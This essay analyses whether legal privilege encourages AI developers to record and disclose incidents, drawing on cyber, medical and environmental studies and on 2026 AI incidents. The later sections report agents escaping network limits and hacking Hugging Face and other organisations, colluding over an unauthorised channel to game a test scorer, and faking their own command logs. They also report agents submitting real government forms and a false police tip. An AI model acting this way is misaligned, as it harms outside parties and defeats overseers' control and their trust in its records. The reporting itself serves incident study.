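This factual account would more than satisfy California's requirement for a short, plain statement. The report would leave out the lawyers' views on whether the company owes the claimant money, what its chances are in court and which employees would make good witnesses. The company should write the account separately instead of deleting passages from the lawyers' document, so that nobody can mistake one for a version of the other.

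A company can lose legal protection for a document by describing it aloud to a regulator. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), lawyers for a cable manufacturer described their notes of employee interviews aloud to the Securities and Exchange Commission but did not hand them over. A federal magistrate judge in Florida found little difference between reading a document to an opponent and giving the opponent a copy, and held that the company had waived work-product protection for the notes its lawyers described.

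A developer also cannot leave out an inconvenient fact by calling it analysis. If it told Commerce that nothing similar had happened before, the March message would show that the statement was false. A person can commit a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001 by knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency or concealing a material fact she is legally required to disclose.

The arrangement works well for a company that, like Target, has kept its engineers' investigation separate from its lawyers'. The engineers can send their root-cause analysis to NIST, since the company never claimed privilege for it, and the lawyers can withhold theirs. A plaintiff could obtain the engineers' analysis, but she could have done so even if it had not gone to NIST.

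A company whose only analysis is privileged can either hand it over and probably lose the privilege, or report what the agent did without fully explaining why. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice may not have the second option, because the Code calls for a root-cause analysis. If such a developer sends a privileged analysis to the EU's AI Office, an American plaintiff can argue that it waived the privilege, and the argument would be stronger because signing the Code was voluntary. The developer would do better to have its engineers write a separate analysis for the AI Office and to assume from the start that a jury may read it.

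## Does legal exposure make companies record less?

A developer that expects a jury to read its root-cause analysis may decide not to write one. This worry is the main argument for giving incident records more legal protection, and the argument has five premises:

1. A candid record raises the amount a company can expect to pay in lawsuits and penalties.
2. Companies foresee this when they decide what to write.
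3. They therefore write less, or share less of what they write.
4. Legal protection would lead them to write and share more.
5. The additional learning would reduce harm.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. If a hospital hides its errors to protect its reputation, for example, keeping its records out of court will not make it more open. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, medicine and environmental regulation rather than AI.

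### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a root-cause analysis would be worth $2 million to a developer, after paying for the engineers' time, because it would prevent later failures. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the analysis would surface in a lawsuit and add $30 million to what the developer has to pay. The expected legal cost is $3 million, which exceeds the benefit, so a developer that cares only about money won't write the analysis.

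In general, such a developer writes the analysis if V > p × D, where V is its value to the developer, p is the probability that it surfaces and D is the liability it would add. With V at $2 million and D at $30 million, the developer would write it if p were below about 6.7%. Protection therefore doesn't have to be complete to change the decision, and other measures can change it too:

| Change to the example | Value of writing the analysis | Expected liability | Does the developer write it? |
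|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| A privilege halves the chance that it surfaces | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| The same privilege, but few engineers may read the analysis | $1 million | $1.5 million | No |
| A 10% chance of a $20 million fine for not investigating | $2 million, plus $2 million in expected fines avoided | $3 million | Yes |
| Nine other developers would each gain $500,000 from reading it | $2 million to the developer, $6.5 million in total | $3 million | No |
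| Developers must contribute an analysis to read other companies' | $3.5 million | $3 million | Yes |

The third row shows that the restrictions on readers that come with attorney-client privilege can cost a company more than the privilege saves.

If companies are fined for failing to investigate, claimants can still use any analysis the companies produce. But a company can comply by writing a vague document that teaches nobody anything. Current rules on lost evidence do not solve this problem, because they punish companies for losing records, not for failing to write them.

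When other developers would benefit, the analysis is worth more than twice its expected liability, but the company that writes it receives less than a third of that value. An exchange in which companies read each other's analyses could solve this, because access to the others' work is worth $1.5 million in the table. However, circulating an analysis also makes it more likely to surface, and if that chance rose above about 11.7%, the developer would again refuse to write it.

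Protection also reduces what claimants recover. Most of the $3 million would go to people the developer had injured. They lose it only if the company would have written the analysis without protection, since otherwise there would have been no analysis to use. Suppose 100 developers have incidents. An analysis is worth $4 million to 60 of them, who would write it anyway, and $2 million to the other 40, who would write it only with protection. A complete privilege would produce 40 more analyses, worth $80 million to the companies that write them, and would cost people suing the other 60 companies an expected $180 million. If nine other developers could read each new analysis, the benefit would rise by another $180 million, but a privilege doesn't by itself make anyone share. The case for protection therefore depends heavily on how many companies would have investigated properly without it.

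### Whether candour raises liability

A root-cause analysis can hurt a company in a particular lawsuit, but how much depends on the other evidence. If a jury in the invented case would find negligence from the March message and the filter's change history alone, the analysis mainly saves the claimant the cost of an expert. It would hurt the company more if the only other evidence were thousands of pages of reasoning traces that the claimant's lawyers could not interpret.

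Records may also be less likely to surface than companies fear. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Few lawsuits reach discovery, partly because data breach victims often struggle to show an injury that entitles them to sue.

Medicine offers a test of what happens when an organisation becomes more candid about all its errors. Until 2001 the University of Michigan's health system typically passed a claim to a defence lawyer. From July of that year, it admitted fault and offered compensation whenever an internal investigation found a medical error. If the investigation found none, it explained why and defended the claim. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change:

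| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims each month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits each month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs fell by about 59% relative to the health system's revenue. If candour always raised liability, they should have gone up.

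The comparison has no control group, though. Michigan had capped some malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. Kachalia and colleagues tried to allow for outside trends by comparing actual costs with the health system's forecasts, which were based on its experience before the programme. Costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% lower than forecast. This makes it less likely that the programme raised costs, but the forecasts could have been wrong.

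Michigan's health system also had advantages that other organisations may lack. It employed nearly all its doctors and owned the company that insured them, so it could settle in its own name instead of blaming individuals. It also offered patients money as well as an explanation. The closest equivalent for the AI developer would be to tell the claimant what happened and pay her for the five weeks of missing benefits. The Michigan results are weak evidence of what would happen if a company published its analysis and offered her nothing.

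A candid document can probably raise the cost of a particular lawsuit, but it is much less certain that candour raises a company's total costs.

### What cybersecurity lawyers tell investigators

A company may still act on an exaggerated fear of liability. The best evidence on this comes from the study of American cyber incident response by Schwarcz and colleagues, who interviewed 69 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), lists 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The researchers focused on the companies that handle the most incidents. They spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and to investigators from 65% of the comparable security companies.

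Lawyers can affect what companies record because they often run the whole response to a security incident. Many insurers' emergency numbers lead directly to a law firm, which then chooses the investigator. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

The researchers questioned 23 of the lawyers in detail about the advice they give. All 23 said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling of 2020, but had gone without one in more than 75% of cases since. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups".

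Lawyers were more willing to order a report if the client had been breached despite good security. Several said they would be unlikely to want one if the client's security was very poor. The breaches that others could learn the most from were therefore the least likely to be explained in writing. When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable.

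Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One described a client that receives nine suggestions, carries out three and then suffers another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. The list would then be evidence that the client knew what to do. Many lawyers preferred oral recommendations. Investigators objected that employees leave and that some advice is too detailed to say aloud, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. They also said an IT department finds it harder to get money for repairs without a document to show its managers. Most of the lawyers disagreed that oral advice was less likely to be followed, but a sizeable minority shared the investigators' concern, according to Woods and colleagues.

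Insurers could learn from thousands of breaches, but they almost never received anything in writing. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. A broker said lawyers presented slides to insurers but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one insurer rebuilt its method for judging customers' risk without real data from investigations. Insurers mostly accepted the secrecy because they also pay for their customers' lawsuits, so they would also lose money if a customer lost legal privilege.

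### How much the interviews can prove

The interviews show clearly that lawyers discourage written analysis because they anticipate lawsuits. As Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, interviews cannot show how common a practice is or how much harm it causes. The researchers also did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who would be among the few people to know if a company told its outside investigator not to write a report but had its own engineers write one.

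The interviewees also had their own interests. Woods and colleagues did not rely on the interviewees' judgment of the effect on security, partly because people are reluctant to blame their own profession. Investigators earn money from longer investigations, and written recommendations can help them sell further services. Law firms benefit if clients believe that only a lawyer can keep an investigation secret. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the lawyers emphasized lawsuits so much, even though they rarely happen.

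The law review article reports that the researchers recorded no interviews, but the companion paper reports that they recorded those where the participant agreed. Either way, many of the quotations come from a note-taker, so their exact wording deserves less weight than the practices they describe, which recur across interviews.

In January 2022, while their research was still under way, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods wrote in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* that it was not clear how big a problem confidentiality was. In their 2023 article, they were much more confident that it does harm. The later interviews explain how the harm could happen, but the researchers did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches afterwards.

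Most interviewees thought fear of liability rarely suppressed the security audits and tests that companies run before a breach, although companies have even less hope of legally protecting these. They thought the benefit of finding a weakness early outweighed the small risk that a plaintiff would later use the results. This counts against a simple version of the theory that legal exposure makes companies record less. Some lawyers did soften alarming language, and one told investigators to leave a damning assessment in draft, but the companies still ran the tests.

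In the worked example, the difference arises because p is low before a breach, when there may never be a lawsuit, and rises as soon as the breach happens. V is also high before the breach because the company can still prevent the damage. If AI developers behave similarly, fear of liability will discourage candid root-cause analysis more than routine safety testing.

### Whether liability suppresses safety work in medicine

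In *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, Hyman and Silver (2005) dispute the long-standing claim by doctors and hospitals that fear of malpractice suits stops them from discussing errors. They argue that the medical profession kept quiet about its mistakes long before such suits became common, and that proponents of the claim had little rigorous evidence for it. In their view, the legal system puts too little pressure on hospitals to become safer.

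Their main example is anaesthesia. In the 1980s American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums. Their professional society studied insurers' files on closed claims and found that many of the worst injuries happened because patients were not getting enough oxygen. The society set standards for monitoring patients during surgery. Deaths and premiums both fell, although better drugs and equipment also helped. In this case lawsuits gave the profession a reason to study its failures and also produced the records it studied.

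To include this effect in the worked example, suppose the $2 million value of the analysis consists of $2.5 million in savings minus $500,000 in engineers' time, and that $2.2 million of the savings comes from avoiding future lawsuits. If a law made the developer immune from all such lawsuits, it would no longer have to fear that the analysis would surface. But the developer still would not write the analysis, because it would now save only $300,000, less than the engineers' time costs. Immunity for the conduct can therefore remove an incentive to write the analysis that protecting only the record would leave in place.

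Internal reporting at Michigan also casts doubt on the idea that greater openness makes staff record less. Kachalia and colleagues found that incidents reported to the health system's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. These included potential injuries and other concerns, so staff were recording near misses too. Staff made these reports even though the health system used its investigations to decide when to admit fault to patients.

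The programme may not have caused the increase, because reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,660 in 2001, before it began. Michigan law also gave some protection to hospitals' reviews of their own care, so staff already had some legal protection when they wrote reports. The figures do show that a hospital can admit errors to patients and still receive far more reports from its staff.

### Whether protection produces more openness

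Even if fear of liability suppresses records, legal protection might not bring them back. Most American states have a peer-review privilege, which keeps a hospital committee's assessment of a doctor's work out of malpractice suits. Supporters argued that it would make committees more willing to deal with bad doctors. Scheutzow tested this in *State Medical Peer Review* (1999) by comparing the strength of each state's protection with the number of disciplinary actions its hospitals reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. Hospitals in states with stronger protection did not report more disciplinary actions.

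This is evidence against the specific promise supporters made, but weaker evidence about learning. A committee that changes how nurses label drugs may prevent many injuries without disciplining anyone. Hospitals can also avoid making a report by giving a doctor only a short suspension. Nearly every state had some kind of privilege, so Scheutzow was mostly comparing stronger protection with weaker, and her results do not show what would happen if a state had none.

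Environmental law provides a better comparison because only some states adopted protection. In 1993 Oregon created a privilege for environmental audits, in which companies check whether they comply with environmental law. More than 20 states followed with an audit privilege, relief from penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or both. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing plants and found no sign that plants in states with these laws audited more than plants elsewhere.

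Many companies had other reasons to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that conducted audits said they wanted to find violations before government inspectors did. These companies resemble the 60 developers in the worked example that would write an analysis anyway. Giving them a privilege keeps their audits secret but produces little additional auditing.

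The state laws may have had little effect because they offered only partial protection. A state privilege does not normally bind a federal court applying federal environmental law, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed these privileges. A company could therefore follow its state's rules and still have its audit used against it in a federal case. The same problem would arise if a state created a privilege for AI incident analysis and Congress did not.

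The federal agency preferred to reduce penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008) studied this policy in *Coerced Confessions* and found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for them, or if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure. Both protection and the threat of being caught therefore seemed to encourage disclosure. However, the policy protected companies from some consequences of the violation itself, so the results don't show that protecting the record alone would work.

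However, cybersecurity lawyers described ordering fewer reports after Capital One made privilege less certain, which suggests they might order more if a statute made it certain again. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on lawyers' recollections, and nobody has yet observed such an increase. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for incident response partly for this reason, combined with a duty to disclose evidence. Of the five premises, the claim that protection would restore candour has the weakest support, at least for a privilege without a duty or threat of enforcement.

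### Whether more learning reduces harm

Anaesthesia shows that studying failures can prevent injuries, but it isn't a test of protected records, because the profession learned mainly from lawsuits. Toffel and Short's second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that plants that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies that volunteer for such a programme may already be more committed to improving, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from self-policing.

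Kachalia and colleagues mention safer care as one possible reason for the drop in claims at Michigan, but they did not measure injuries there. They also mention patients' satisfaction with an honest explanation and the health system's refusal to pay weak claims as possible reasons.

A written analysis only helps if somebody acts on it. Woods and colleagues note that the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents described learning and improving as one of the most important parts of the response and one of the most often omitted. Earlier studies found that companies did not always identify root causes or share what they had learned, even internally. If a client carries out only three of nine recommendations, six weaknesses remain, even if the analysis was candid. The last premise is plausible and some evidence supports it, but it holds only if the people who can make repairs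 receive the analysis and have the money and authority to use it.

### Other reasons for silence

A company may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with lawsuits, and a privilege would barely affect most of them.

Reputation is one reason companies say little about how they lost data. State laws usually require a company to tell people that it has lost their personal data but not to explain in detail how it happened. A company that says no more than the law requires avoids embarrassing news coverage, even if nobody sues. Keeping the company's analysis of the incident out of court would not remove this reason for silence. A confidentiality rule might, if it covered reports to a regulator and companies trusted the regulator to prevent leaks.

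Trade secrets are probably a bigger obstacle for AI developers than for most victims of a data breach. A useful explanation of an agent's behaviour may reveal how the company trained it, which safeguards it uses and how to get around them. The developer might not want competitors to read the analysis, even if no court could see it. The medical and cybersecurity studies did not measure this, so how much it matters for AI is a matter of judgement.

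Workload and cost can prevent a company from writing the analysis. Woods and colleagues report that insurers typically negotiated investigators' fees down by about 30%. Investigators then have less time for each incident, and the final report is easy to omit once the attacker is out of the network. Some of the decline that lawyers attributed to the Capital One ruling may therefore have been caused by pressure on fees.

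The final explanation is that nobody requires a company to write or share the analysis. Cybersecurity offers good evidence for this, because companies there do write and share it when somebody with power over them requires it. After a breach of payment-card data, companies' contracts require them to have a certified investigator examine the breach and to share the results with the card industry. Companies comply even though plaintiffs can obtain the report, as Target accepted in its own case.

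Schwarcz and colleagues found the same pattern with regulators and insurers. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because clients dealt with it on other matters and needed to stay on good terms with it. Many lawyers saw no point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which in their view either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies severely whether or not they cooperated. A state insurance regulator that could revoke a company's licence could usually get information about breaches. In one case a foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigator's report, and the client handed the report over.

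These examples suggest that companies can often overcome their fear of liability when staying silent would also hurt them. But the fear can still affect what they record, as the theory predicts. One lawyer ordered a full report only when a breach had affected nobody, because no plaintiff would then ask to see it.

Near misses have no victims who might sue, so if fear of lawsuits were the main reason for poor records, companies should record them more freely than accidents. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. In the invented case, no lawyer told the engineers to keep quiet in March. They wrote nothing because the filter had worked, they had other things to do, and no rule required a record. A privilege would probably not have changed that, but a rule requiring them to write up every blocked escape might have.

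## What AI developers recorded and disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of how their agents had entered other people's systems. No US statute protected those accounts as the Moran bill would, so a plaintiff could try to use them in court. The accounts give some idea of how much a developer will disclose without special protection, and which subjects it avoids.

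### What developers said in 2025

Developers said much less about their own failures in 2025 than in 2026. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, looked for companies' frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It found no information about such frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although the companies may have had internal ones.

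Anthropic and OpenAI published regular reports in 2025, but these were mostly about criminals and state-backed groups misusing their products. Such reports are less damaging to a company than admitting that its own safeguards failed. OpenAI's explanation of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users was an exception, since it described the company's own failure.

The institute also asked companies how they respond to incidents. OpenAI said it had formal plans, some specific to AI safety, with response leads, staff on call and thresholds for escalating a problem. It said it could withdraw a model worldwide and had done so with GPT-4o. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could restore an earlier model within 12 hours and had run a live emergency drill in the past year. It also reported having a named incident commander and a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies.

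Both answers are mainly about stopping a failure. As the institute published them, neither mentions recording near misses or writing a root-cause analysis, though OpenAI said it had built past lessons into its plans. Outsiders could not check the answers at the time, but they learned more about OpenAI's arrangements in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

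Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI did not yet know this. In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

- **May:** Agents in training tried to get around limits on their internet access. By 26 May some had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed.
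- **27 June:** A security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took it offline, saved its contents and resumed the tests two days later.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, partly by using login details that other people had exposed online.
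- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It worked out that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face on 20 July.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's records therefore helped OpenAI identify its own incident.

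Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A company's lawyers usually fear this kind of admission. Like the March message in the invented case, the events of May and June are evidence that the company had notice of the danger. OpenAI disclosed them about six weeks after the intrusion.

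OpenAI said much less about why it had not acted on them. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communications in early July. OpenAI left its handling of such incidents to a separate review, so the report describes in detail how the agents got into Hugging Face but contains little about the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. A negligence claim could depend on that decision. OpenAI did not give legal risk as the reason for the omission, and reviewing management decisions may take longer than reconstructing what software did. OpenAI also withheld the name of a second organisation, whose service the agents had used to store files.

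OpenAI wrote that it worked on the response with outside counsel and with experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. That description would help OpenAI claim privilege over CrowdStrike's work. Elsewhere in the report, however, OpenAI described CrowdStrike's job as checking key findings and helping to improve technology, policies and procedures. This would help an opponent contest the claim, because such work resembles the security advice that a court ordered Clark Hill to disclose.

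### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also brought in METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

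The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

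OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Outside scrutiny improved the evidence, but only because OpenAI agreed to provide more.

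The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid what they were doing. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. METR had recently called for investigations that cover some of these subjects. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned repairs would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

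The inquiry was also limited to dates after the warnings in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed them to quote the agents' reasoning directly only 30 times. The reason usually given for such limits is intellectual property, not legal privilege, which suggests that protecting the report from lawsuits would not have made it much fuller. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

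They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission shows that investigators who depend on a company's invitation can also become cautious. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

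Even the records were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent at least once made it look as if it had run a different command. The examples they found were small and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden changes. If an agent can falsify its own log, it will also be harder to persuade a judge to admit the log as evidence.

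The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on other AI agents to analyse it. These agents made mistakes and in one case missed a large amount of data. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by 24 July it had found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed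 the intrusion.

Anthropic could do this review because it generally stores the transcripts of such tests. If it had deleted them after 90 days, like the developer in the invented case, the transcripts from before 24 April would have been gone by the time of the review.

Anthropic explained the cause fairly candidly. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A plaintiff could quote this as evidence that the company failed to take inexpensive precautions. Anthropic also reported that one of its models recognised that its target was real and continued the attack.

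Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers look for causes without blaming individuals. Anthropic thus committed to making repairs without quite admitting legal fault.

Anthropic did not name the three organisations. It planned to release only one transcript at first, lightly redacted, and said it was protecting the organisations affected. It carried out the review with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. At OpenAI, METR had been unable to test the main model.

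Anthropic then widened its search. Its 31 August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that models had exploited faults in the company's own test environments without compromising anything outside them. These were near misses, which companies seldom publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later disclosed a fourth intrusion. All four had happened in tests built by the same outside partner, a pattern nobody could have seen from a single incident.

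### Agents on government websites

The next disclosures involved public bodies. In September, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

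On 9 October Anthropic published a group of cases that it considered much less serious than its earlier ones. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one that closely resembles the invented case. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead.

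Anthropic did not name the agency. The State Department separately confirmed that it had received 20 visa applications from Anthropic's models. All were incomplete, and according to NDTV Profit the department processed none of them. News accounts disagree about when the applications arrived. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them all in 2026, as does Hoefer. Anthropic found the incidents in late September 2026, so it had overlooked most of the applications for either a month or two or more than a year, depending on which dates are right.

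The other prominent case was a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, an Anthropic model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The website's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its report on 9 October, and the police issued their own statement the same day.

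Anthropic found most of the cases it published in October by reviewing its own transcripts. It withheld the names of most of the outside organizations involved. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, attributes this to requests from some of those affected. Withholding names in such cases may protect the victim as well as the developer.

The following table compares how quickly developers told those affected. All dates are in 2026 unless it says otherwise.

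| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Told those affected | Time from learning to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Same day |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| Visa applications | May, and August 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 8 October | One to two weeks or so |
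| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 days |

### Whether disclosure was punished

Several official inquiries followed, but it is unclear whether disclosure caused them. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The disclosure may still have made the commission's work easier, since investigators can learn from OpenAI's report which alerts and decisions to ask about.

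In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, so OpenAI might well have faced questions even if it had published only a short notice. The access to the Medicare portal led to a hearing in Australia.

News coverage of these incidents describes inquiries and criticism, but no fines, lawsuits by affected organisations or formal demands to preserve evidence. Private settlements and confidential demands would not appear in that coverage, and lawsuits can be filed years after an incident.

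There is some evidence that delay was punished more than disclosure. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", even though the tip had not harmed the investigation. They also criticised Anthropic's safeguards. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded to the October disclosures by telling developers that notifying those affected was "not optional", according to PJ Media. Hoefer reports that within days the Force had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing an incident-reporting process.

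The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July were more serious, but Anthropic had told the affected organisations within three days of finding them. The stronger reaction to the October cases is consistent with officials mainly punishing delay. However, the October cases also involved government agencies as victims, came after months of similar news, and were the first to arise after the president created the Force, and any of these differences could explain the reaction.

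The criticism from Philadelphia also combines two kinds of delay. The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, but Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72 of those days. The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic had searched its old transcripts. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and avoided the criticism. Punishing a company for the first 72 days could therefore discourage it from looking, unless it also faces a penalty for failing to look. Punishing it for the other nine days, when Anthropic knew that the police had a false statement in their records, is easier to justify.

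### How far these cases can be generalised

These disclosures are evidence against the strongest form of the argument that companies will stay silent without legal protection. OpenAI described warnings it had failed to act on, and Anthropic listed precautions it had not taken, though both could have published much less.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had strong reasons to publish something. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew about its own role, and could have identified OpenAI from the evidence it had collected. Once Anthropic had notified several organisations and public agencies, it could not count on all of them to keep quiet. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed the necessary documents in late October, according to a photograph caption in Hoefer's article. A company that hides a serious problem from new investors risks being sued, so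 the risk of lawsuits can encourage companies to disclose problems as well as to hide them.

Nobody can count the incidents that developers found but did not disclose, or those they never found. Outsiders sometimes discover such incidents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI. But in several of the cases in the table, the victims had not noticed any trace of the incident. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report did not know that anyone had broken in, and the Philadelphia police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

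Counts of published incidents are therefore better evidence of which companies search for incidents than of whose agents misbehave. Anthropic's July review is rare in also giving the total number of test runs. Six of the 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers only one company's hacking tests, in which several runs shared the same faulty setup, and it counts only the intrusions that the company's search could recognise.

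## Protection for the person who reports

An AI developer can disclose only what it knows, and the first person to know is often the engineer who made the mistake. In the invented case, a member of the team that loosened the network filter in May might have remembered a week later that nobody had restored it. If she had said so, the agent would probably not have escaped in June. Legal privilege would not have encouraged her to speak, because it belongs to the company, which can waive it and dismiss her. Aviation has long protected the individual who reports.

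### How pilots report to NASA

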